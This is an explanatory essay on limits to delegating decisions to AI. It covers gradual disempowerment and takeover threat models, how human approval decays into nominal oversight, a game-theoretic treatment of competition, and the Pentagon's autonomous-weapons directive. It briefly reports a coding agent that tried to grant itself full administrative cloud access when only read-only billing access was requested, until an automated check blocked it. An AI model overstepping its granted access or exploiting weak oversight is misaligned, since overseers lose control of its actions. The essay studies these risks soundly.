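# Limits on handing decisions to AI as a safeguard against catastrophe

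## What it means to give AI power, and how it can be limited

Governments, companies and armed forces now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make many decisions that people used to make. A *delegation limit* is a rule that restricts which decisions an AI system may make or carry out, or on what terms. Many of these rules have everyday purposes, such as preventing fraud or settling who pays when something goes wrong. They may also guard against catastrophe, since people could gradually hand an AI system a dangerous amount of power.

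Suppose a furniture maker buys an AI system to recommend purchases of timber and fittings, and its three buyers check every recommendation. The recommendations are good, so after a year the firm lets the system place small orders on its own, and two years later gives it control of the whole purchasing budget. The buyers retire or move to other work. Then the managing director suspects that the system has made the firm too dependent on one supplier, but finds that nobody on the staff knows the contracts, prices or rival suppliers well enough to take over purchasing again.

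The firm acted willingly at every step. Its system holds *granted power*, which is authority or control that people or institutions knowingly hand to an AI system, usually in small steps. If the system had copied the finance director's password and opened credit lines that nobody had approved, it would hold *seized power*, which is control that an AI system takes against the will of those responsible for it. Most attention has gone to seized power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power, and deliberately sets other routes aside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a broader term, "loss of control", for any scenario in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The possible causes include deliberate human decisions to release highly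 autonomous systems and a slow build-up of AI influence in the economy, culture and government.

Power that people grant to an AI system can also help it seize more. Bales uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent towards many kinds of goal. Money is the plainest example, so a system that already runs a budget starts well ahead of one that does not. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares the ordinary precaution of limiting access to hiring a contractor, whom the client pays but does not give access to the company bank account. Carlsmith doubts that people will stay so careful with AI. He imagines laboratory chimpanzees, bred to be cleverer than humans, that can design vaccines and win elections for whoever uses them. Somebody would always have a pressing reason to use them, each use would give them a little more influence, and eventually they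 would find an opportunity worth taking.

An AI agent with permission to assign roles can, carelessly or deliberately, grant far more access than anyone intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. Nothing in the description suggests that the agent was scheming to gain control.

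*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its principals (the people or institutions it acts for) do not share. A misaligned system may try to seize power to further its aims, or it can do damage with authority it already has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives two modest examples: an AI system in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud, and an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. Misalignment is also hard to detect before a system is given authority. Good test results persuade people to give a system more authority, but, as Carlsmith points out, they reveal little about how it will behave in situations the tests did not cover.

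A *granted-power catastrophe* is severe and lasting harm that an AI system causes, or that people can no longer prevent, because of authority they gave it. It does not require dramatic misalignment. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI system did exactly as its operators told it, because the economy and politics would no longer need people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides this route into four steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their own meaningful influence erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent.

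Each step needs its own argument, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that delegation alone does not lead to the last one. People who delegate may still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The furniture maker can hire a buyer from a competitor, but not if every competitor has let its buyers go too. Roughly, a catastrophe differs from a firm's bad year in that there are no competent people left elsewhere to draw on. The early steps are familiar from working life, but the last is a conjecture about a world with far more delegation than today's.

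### Four kinds of limit

Delegation limits come in four main kinds. The furniture maker could have adopted any of them.

- **Required human approval:** no order goes out until a buyer has signed it.
- **Caps on autonomous authority:** the system may spend up to $1,000 an order and $20,000 a month without asking.
- **Expiry and review:** the system's permission to buy lapses every December unless the board, having looked at the results, renews it.
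- **Duties to preserve human capacity:** for one week in each quarter, employees do the purchasing without the system.

These four limits fail in different ways. Approval depends on the signer paying attention. A cap avoids that problem, but someone has to set it at the right level, and size is only one measure of what a decision can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting that email. With an expiry date, the arrangement ends unless someone decides to renew it. This offers little protection if the firm cannot manage without the system, which is why the duty to preserve capacity supports the other three limits.

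All four govern what people hand over to an AI system. *Containment* instead restricts what the system can do even if it tries to exceed its authority, for instance by isolating it from outside networks.

### How much a person still decides

Under *human approval*, or a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Under *human supervision*, or a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under *full autonomy*, or a human out of the loop, the system acts without human input. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used the three loop terms to classify robotic weapons.

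The levels are not sharply separated. A US Army publication described C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, as a system in which a human operator certifies the target, which is human approval. But Peter Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that in practice the operator has only a veto, has half a second to use it, and will seldom challenge what looks like the machine's better judgment. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. The general term for approval or supervision that formally exists but rarely changes the outcome is *nominal oversight*.

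The level of human involvement can also be just a setting on the machine. The SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010, could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Official terms differ too. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision, which many readers would assume it excludes.

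Outside the military, people often choose to move from approving an AI's actions to supervising it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its systems. Experienced users were more willing to let the coding agent run without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. So people who stop approving each step may still be paying attention, but focusing on what they think matters.

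### Formal and real authority

A person with every right to refuse may still have little control over what is decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic explanation. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority when others are better informed.

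In their model a principal and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at the start. Some would be so bad that neither party would pick blindly. With effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she takes her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies above 0 and at most at 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because something positive beats a blind choice. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

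*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The subordinate has real authority whenever he knows and his superior does not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. For illustration, if *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.95, his choice goes through about 86% of the time, even though she could veto it every time.

In this model, the principal rubber-stamps because it is the best she can do with what she knows, not because she is lazy or deceived. Aghion and Tirole show that she does it more when she is overloaded or must decide in a hurry. AI creates both conditions, since it works fast and one person may have to oversee a great many systems. The model also assumes that α is above zero and that the principal can count on this, which matters more with AI than with employees. If an AI system is misaligned, its favourite option may have negative value for her. She would then do better to refuse it, but she has no way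 of telling when that is the case.

Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction to companies that buy AI advice in *Behavioural feasible set*. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. Park adds that some of this authority may belong to the vendor. He compared Meta's Llama model before and after the training that fits a model to its developer's values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave good reason to, so a manager who takes its advice is partly taking the vendor's.

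Two further effects widen the gap between formal and real authority. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when evidence of an error is in plain view. *Skill decay* is people's loss of the ability to do a task because they leave it to machines. In the model, skill decay makes information harder for the principal to obtain, so *E* falls even when she has time to look. Formal authority can stay intact throughout, as it did for the managing director of the furniture firm.

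Figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 show how weak human approval can become as a safeguard. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before many of its actions, and they approved 97% of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that rate alone proves little. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most subscribers in place of step-by-step human approval.

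Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, a rule that catches one in seven dangerous commands is oversight in name only. However, users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This suggests that people can exercise real authority over a machine's proposals if the proposals are few and large enough to be worth thinking about.

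### What decides whether a limit holds

Three questions apply to any limit on delegating decisions to AI: what does it restrict, who gains by escaping it, and who can detect and punish a breach?

A rule as worded often limits less than its title suggests. A purchasing system capped at $1,000 per order, with no monthly limit, can still spend any amount by placing many orders. A rule that a sentry robot may fire only on command restricts how soldiers use the robot but doesn't remove its automatic mode.

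The people or organisations that the rule slows down usually have more to gain from breaking it, and are more likely to do so, than the AI system itself. The temptation grows when rivals delegate freely, and some writers conclude that competition will defeat such limits altogether. But the temptation exists even without rivals. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. They did so to avoid interruptions.

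Whether anyone detects and punishes violations of a limit on AI depends on whether someone other than the user oversees it. In a company that uses Claude Code, for example, an administrator can lock the permission setting for all staff. A developer who works alone sets the limit and benefits from breaking it, and nobody else would know if they did.

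## The argument that competition will defeat such limits

A developer working alone who switches off an AI system's permission checks saves a few minutes a day, but a firm may have to switch them off to stay in business once its rivals have. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this pressure could lead people to lose control of their economies, governments and cultures without any AI system seizing power. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, holds that this could happen even with perfectly obedient AI.

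### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people's interests as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them healthy, educated and moderately content, whatever its leaders think of them.

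AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. If machines do most of the work, a government can live on taxes from the companies that own them and use machines to police its citizens. People's deliberate control over institutions would also weaken. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can manage without the strikers, and voters can hardly judge laws that AI systems draft and only AI systems fully understand. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and capable AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do.

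People could lose control to AI without anyone wanting it. A manager who replaces a team with a cheaper AI system helps the firm survive, and a minister who does without AI analysts may fall behind a neighbouring country that uses them. People who resist the pressure eventually lose their positions to people who don't. The loss of human influence in one institution also spreads to others, because a company that grows rich without workers can spend the money on lobbying a government that no longer depends on workers either. In the end, people can neither command resources nor influence events. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, since people might then be unable to secure even their own survival.

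The argument's early steps are better supported than its later ones. Governments and employers have reasons to look after people they need, but it doesn't follow that they would abandon everyone else, or that people would let them. As Sienicki and Sienicki insist, delegation alone does not make a loss of control permanent, so the argument must also explain why people could not take authority back, and the main explanation offered is competition.

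### Limits as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues recommend delegation limits, and discuss laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, caps on AI autonomy in particular fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. But they doubt these will last. A limit that makes any difference means giving up something valuable, such as speed or profit, and the more people give up, the more they gain by getting round it. A country that enforces a limit alone may also lose business to countries that don't, so the limits need international coordination. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the limits will mostly be "stopgaps", and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the wider process.

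Two earlier works contain parts of this argument. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a society that uses AI to get better and better at pursuing what it can measure, such as reported profits, while losing control over what it cannot measure. In a 2023 survey of large-scale risks from AI, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies, because those respond faster too. In that world, a firm that insists on human approval has higher costs and also loses trading partners.

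*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a similar account that puts more weight on dependence. In it, AI systems start by writing emails, go on to run projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too complex for anyone to follow. Once AI-run firms set the pace, their competitors need more AI to keep up. Meanwhile people lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. On this account, competition gives firms a reason to abandon a limit and later makes the limit too disruptive to restore.

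Competitive pressure is harshest for armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that keeping human operators may come to look irresponsible once machines are faster and cheaper. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe how militaries could lose control by relying on AI, but they still advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to carefully bring AI into command and control, because they consider both increasingly essential to military strength.

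### A game with two rivals

A small game makes the logic easier to check. Suppose the furniture maker has one rival, and both firms require a human buyer to sign every order. Each can keep this limit or let its AI system buy alone. The table below shows hypothetical profits, with the furniture maker's first in each cell and the rival's second.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
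| **Furniture maker keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **Furniture maker delegates** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If the rival keeps the limit, the furniture maker earns 13 by delegating and 10 by keeping the limit too. If the rival delegates, the furniture maker earns 8 by delegating and 6 by keeping the limit. Delegating is better in both cases, which makes it a *dominant* strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both firms delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept the limit. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses the same structure to model people who accept AI output without checking it. Each saves time, but together they lower the standard of what everyone relies on.

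A regulator can change the result by punishing delegation. Let *p* be the penalty a firm expects to pay for delegating. If only one firm delegates, it gets 13 − *p*, which is less than 10 if *p* is above 3. If both delegate, each gets 8 − *p*, which is less than 6 if *p* is above 2. An expected penalty above 3 therefore makes keeping the limit the better choice whatever the rival does. The actual fine must be larger, because inspectors miss some breaches. If they catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 12.

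If weaker enforcement reduces the expected penalty to 2.5, a firm whose rival keeps the limit earns 10.5 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival has already broken the limit, the firm earns 5.5 by breaking it too and 6 by keeping it. Each firm therefore earns more by doing the opposite of the other, so one of them delegates and treats the fine as a cost of business.

A limit can fail without anyone weakening it if what it forbids becomes more profitable. Suppose AI improves so that delegating alone pays 20 instead of 13, a lead that an AI company might hope to gain by handing its own research to AI. The expected penalty must now exceed 10, and if inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 40. An expected penalty of 5, which was more than enough before, would no longer work, because a firm whose rival kept the limit could earn 15 by breaking it.

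The problem changes if the lone delegator's payoff returns to 13 but each firm earns 12 when both delegate, perhaps because better systems cut waste throughout the industry. Delegating still dominates, but the firms now prefer delegating together to holding back together, so they are no longer in a dilemma and have no reason to ask for a regulator. Only harm to outsiders can now justify the limit. Joint delegation brings the firms 24 in total instead of 20, so on a simple count the limit is worth keeping if joint delegation would harm everyone else by more than 4. Enforcing the limit would also take a larger expected penalty, above 6 instead of above 3, because a firm whose rival delegates now loses 6 by holding back.

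Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this last version, in which almost everybody eventually becomes an outsider. International agreements among the competitors would not help much, because the competitors would be content.

### Whether AI could help people coordinate

The most detailed published criticism of the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who works on the risk that AI will concentrate power. He finds that the convincing versions of the paper's argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than nobody. Perhaps some dozens of people control the few governments and companies that lead in AI. If their AI systems truly serve them, these people will have truthful, superhuman advisers that can warn them when they are about to lose control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier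 to sustain.

Repeating the game every year can give each firm a reason to keep the limit. Suppose that each firm keeps it for as long as the other does, and that after any breach both delegate for good. With the original payoffs, a firm that breaks the limit gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it does better to comply if it expects to stay in business for at least two years after the first. If delegating alone yields 20, the first-year gain is 10, and the later losses take more than five years to outweigh it. The threat of permanent delegation works only if each firm can detect the other's breach and cannot drive the other out of business by delegating alone for one year.

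Some experimental evidence suggests that delegation can even help groups cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people handed their choices in a group game to an autonomous but constrained agent. The agent worked as a commitment because its owner could not change course or react in anger to others' choices. But a player who picks an agent with a known strategy gives away much less control than a company that lets a system run its purchasing. Rivals may also have a common interest in limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that a state may be safer if people keep authority over its adversary's weapons as well as its own.

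Kulveit's answer depends on whom the AI systems would serve. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post he wrote shortly after the paper, he argues that the most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, and so will be aligned to those institutions rather than to any particular person. In a comment on Davidson's post, he extended this to leaders, writing that the person nominally in charge of a state is often more its servant than its master. He gave the example of the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he has little say over. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another. The example is good evidence that a ruler can keep formal authority long after losing real authority, but it does little to show that rulers can lose real authority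 without a fight.

Davidson also made the best case he could against his own view. Developers might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and because honest warnings embarrass the developer. Two countries might also be unable to trust each other's AI systems. An inspecting system would need to see the training data and code of the rival's system, but the rival would refuse in case the inspector passed on its secrets. Davidson found this case more persuasive than he had expected, but he still guesses that, if researchers solve the alignment problem, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

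His few dozen leaders might coordinate over the most advanced systems, but millions of ordinary firms also delegate decisions. Hila notes that cooperation gets harder as groups grow, because each member can enjoy the benefits without contributing. A government would have to bind those firms, and people's safety would then depend on whether that government still answers to them. Human approval would do little to reassure the public if the human belonged to a small group that had taken all the power.

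### Owners, voters and protesters

Davidson's economic objection is that people will own the machines, so even if human wages vanish, the income will go to the owners of capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half. Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so this solution relies even more on the state. He calls the pattern a shell game. People who worry about the economy expect the state to redistribute income, people who worry about the state expect democracy and culture to restrain it, and people who worry about culture look to the economy or to government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but they all fail if every institution no longer needs people.

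But the links between institutions can also protect people. Voters who still hold power can tax the owners of AI, and people with money can fund newspapers and campaigns. Kulveit is right that the safeguards could fail together, but this does not make joint failure likely.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the paper includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and so treats people as onlookers. Past technologies met organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

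This makes governments more likely to adopt limits, but it is weaker evidence that those limits will last. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the early revolts was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. He contrasts the European Union's stricter laws and China's binding rules with the largely voluntary American approach, and doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. A limit that fails in one country may survive in another, but firms that want to escape it will also be able to move to countries with looser rules.

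### Costly rules that lasted

Societies sometimes keep expensive safety rules for a long time. Drug companies run years of trials before they sell a medicine, and stock exchanges still halt trading automatically when prices plunge. These rules bind every competitor in a market, and a regulator or an exchange can shut out anyone who ignores them, so the expected penalty is above the threshold in the game.

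No such authority stands over rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because, without a way to verify compliance, each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. They rely instead on the threat of sabotage against any state that bids for AI dominance. That threat might deter one huge and visible project, but it is hard to imagine a state sabotaging another because its officials had stopped reading the documents they sign. The claim that limits are only stopgaps is therefore much more plausible between countries than inside a country with a capable regulator.

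One expert survey suggests that competition is a serious danger but does not make every safeguard useless. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which they could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts ranked competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, among the five most severe risks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual, and between 5% and 10% with practical safeguards in place. These are informed guesses, and they concern the hasty release of unsafe systems more than the handing over of decisions. A loss of $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, though that is far less severe than permanent disempowerment.

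### Whether the limits deserve to survive

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, a limit can do harm by working as intended. If an AI system diagnoses patients better than doctors do, a rule that lets doctors overrule it will sometimes cause deaths.

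The objection is strong if people can tell that a system is well aligned, but good test results are weak evidence of that. A mistaken limit is also easier to correct than a mistaken grant of power, provided people can still lift the limit when better evidence arrives. Davidson would rather wait and deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, since a slow process leaves time to learn and AI could help with the response. Waiting is reasonable as long as reversal stays easy. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about dependence, reversal gets harder with every year of delegation, and the clearest evidence of a problem may arrive when too few people can still do the work themselves.

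## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has had a written rule on how much autonomy its weapons may have since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The department's current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. The directive is a hard test for a limit on delegating decisions to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that US officials have openly said rivals might compel them to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also sets this rule itself and can change it.

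### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition depends on who picks the target, so a weapon can qualify without modern AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself. Weapons under human supervision also count, because their operators do not choose the target.

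A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. It can find and track possible targets, rank them, point them out to the operator and time the shot. The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

These distinctions are harder to apply in battle. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

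Classification also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the stricter review, which covers cases like South Korea's sentry robot with its automatic mode. But the stricter review applies only if the weapon is intended to work autonomously, and some weapons that could already choose their own targets are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Commanders need fresh approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but only that order prevents them, because the weapon already has the capability.

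### Human judgment without human approval

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, this requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require them to control the weapon manually or approve every attack, though many people read it as a promise that a person will approve each one.

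Suppose a commander wants to destroy the mobile radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. She studies a valley where they operate, concludes that an attack there would be lawful, and sends a drone to search the valley for two hours and strike any radar of that type. Nobody approves the individual strikes. Her decision to launch could still satisfy the directive, because she used her judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target.

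The directive attaches conditions to this freedom. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for more instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and lawyers must review it. In practice, the directive limits the weapon's autonomous authority more than it requires human approval.

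The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A good argument for this is that a ship under attack from dozens of missiles may not survive if a sailor must approve each shot, while a drone hunting for people in a town may need closer human control. But the flexibility makes violations hard to identify. If the Pentagon decides that a launch order two hours before the strike was enough human judgment, an outsider has no fixed standard for disputing it.

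### Who has to sign

The directive requires human approval of an autonomous weapon, but not of each shot it fires. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

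In the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the time and area of attacks, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and comes with a plan for testing. In the second, they check that tests have confirmed this and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

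As a check on delegation, this review has an advantage over approving each shot. The Pentagon's reviewers have experts to advise them and face a small number of large decisions, like Claude Code's users when they judge whole plans. However, they must predict how a weapon will behave in future battles.

Many weapons never reach them. The table shows how the main exemptions work.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
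|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person | No |
| Supervised weapon defending a base or crewed ship against equipment, such as missiles, in a sudden or massed attack | The machine, though a person can stop it | No |
| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle against equipment | The machine, though a person can stop it | No |
| Other supervised weapons, including any that target people | The machine, though a person can stop it | Yes |
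| Weapon that attacks without supervision | The machine | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval, and could fight a tank formation it happened to meet, provided it did not target people, even though the tanks would have people inside.

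The 2023 version also let the supervisor of a defensive weapon work remotely over a network. This suits a military that wants to spread out its forces, but an enemy who jams the network may cut off the supervisor just as the attack begins. Breaking Defense reports that the weapon may then still fire. That could save the base it defends, but it could also kill people if the weapon makes a mistake, as American Patriot missile batteries did in 2003.

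The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, said that other policies already governed cyber operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He also told reporters that the directive does not cover laboratory work and early field experiments, the stage the most advanced autonomous programs had reached at the time.

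### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who sign the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for waivers.

A waiver covers only the two senior reviews. The requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment are in other parts of the directive and still apply. But without the senior reviews, the main people left to enforce those requirements belong to the service that wants the weapon.

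An exception for emergencies is reasonable in a rule for armed forces. If an enemy suddenly deploys a new drone, people could die while the military waits for six signatures. But the temptation to delegate also tends to be strong in urgent situations. The reviews matter most when a rival is making progress in autonomous weapons, and an official could describe that progress as an urgent military need. The deputy secretary is poorly placed to resist that argument, because the same office issues the directive and helps run the department that wants the weapons.

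### How often the Pentagon has used the reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or that any such weapon had received a waiver.

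If the first explanation is right, program managers may have kept a human operator in charge of selecting targets to avoid review by three senior officials, in which case the rule worked without anyone using it. Less reassuringly, the exemptions may have covered everything the forces wanted to build. Another obstacle was that the 2012 text did not explain how to start a review or whom to ask, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to advise on cases, which Scharre and other experts expected to make approval easier to get.

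The Pentagon has not said since then how many weapons it has reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when an official was asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had undergone review, the official would not comment on individual weapons. That August, a senior official said that the process had started but that he could not say much because the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The outlet asked again but did not get a number. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The 2019 statement therefore remains the last public figure. It shows that the reviews had not stopped any weapon by then, but not whether the prospect of a review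 had discouraged anyone.

### What Congress gets to know

Congress has responded by asking for information in three successive annual defense acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received waivers.

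The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 began requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days of issuing it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the text. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers of any directive that replaces 3000.09.

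This makes it harder to issue waivers routinely in secret, since officials must now give people outside the department a written reason. But the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, and Congress has no vote on it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon need not send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond its estimated length, and that the yearly reports may not mention waivers from earlier years. An emergency waiver could therefore last for a long time without anyone in Congress looking at it again.

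### The order to move faster

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that to keep up with AI's capabilities.

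The memorandum still requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use. In effect, this requires human supervision rather than human approval. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon's new directive to respect the chain of command, but does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment.

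The memorandum cites competition as its reason, saying that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy while rivals pressed on with little regard for human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been blunter in a January memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to weaken limits, and here the people responsible for the limit stated the need for speed as policy. In the following months, the Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic over the use of the company's models in fully autonomous weapons.

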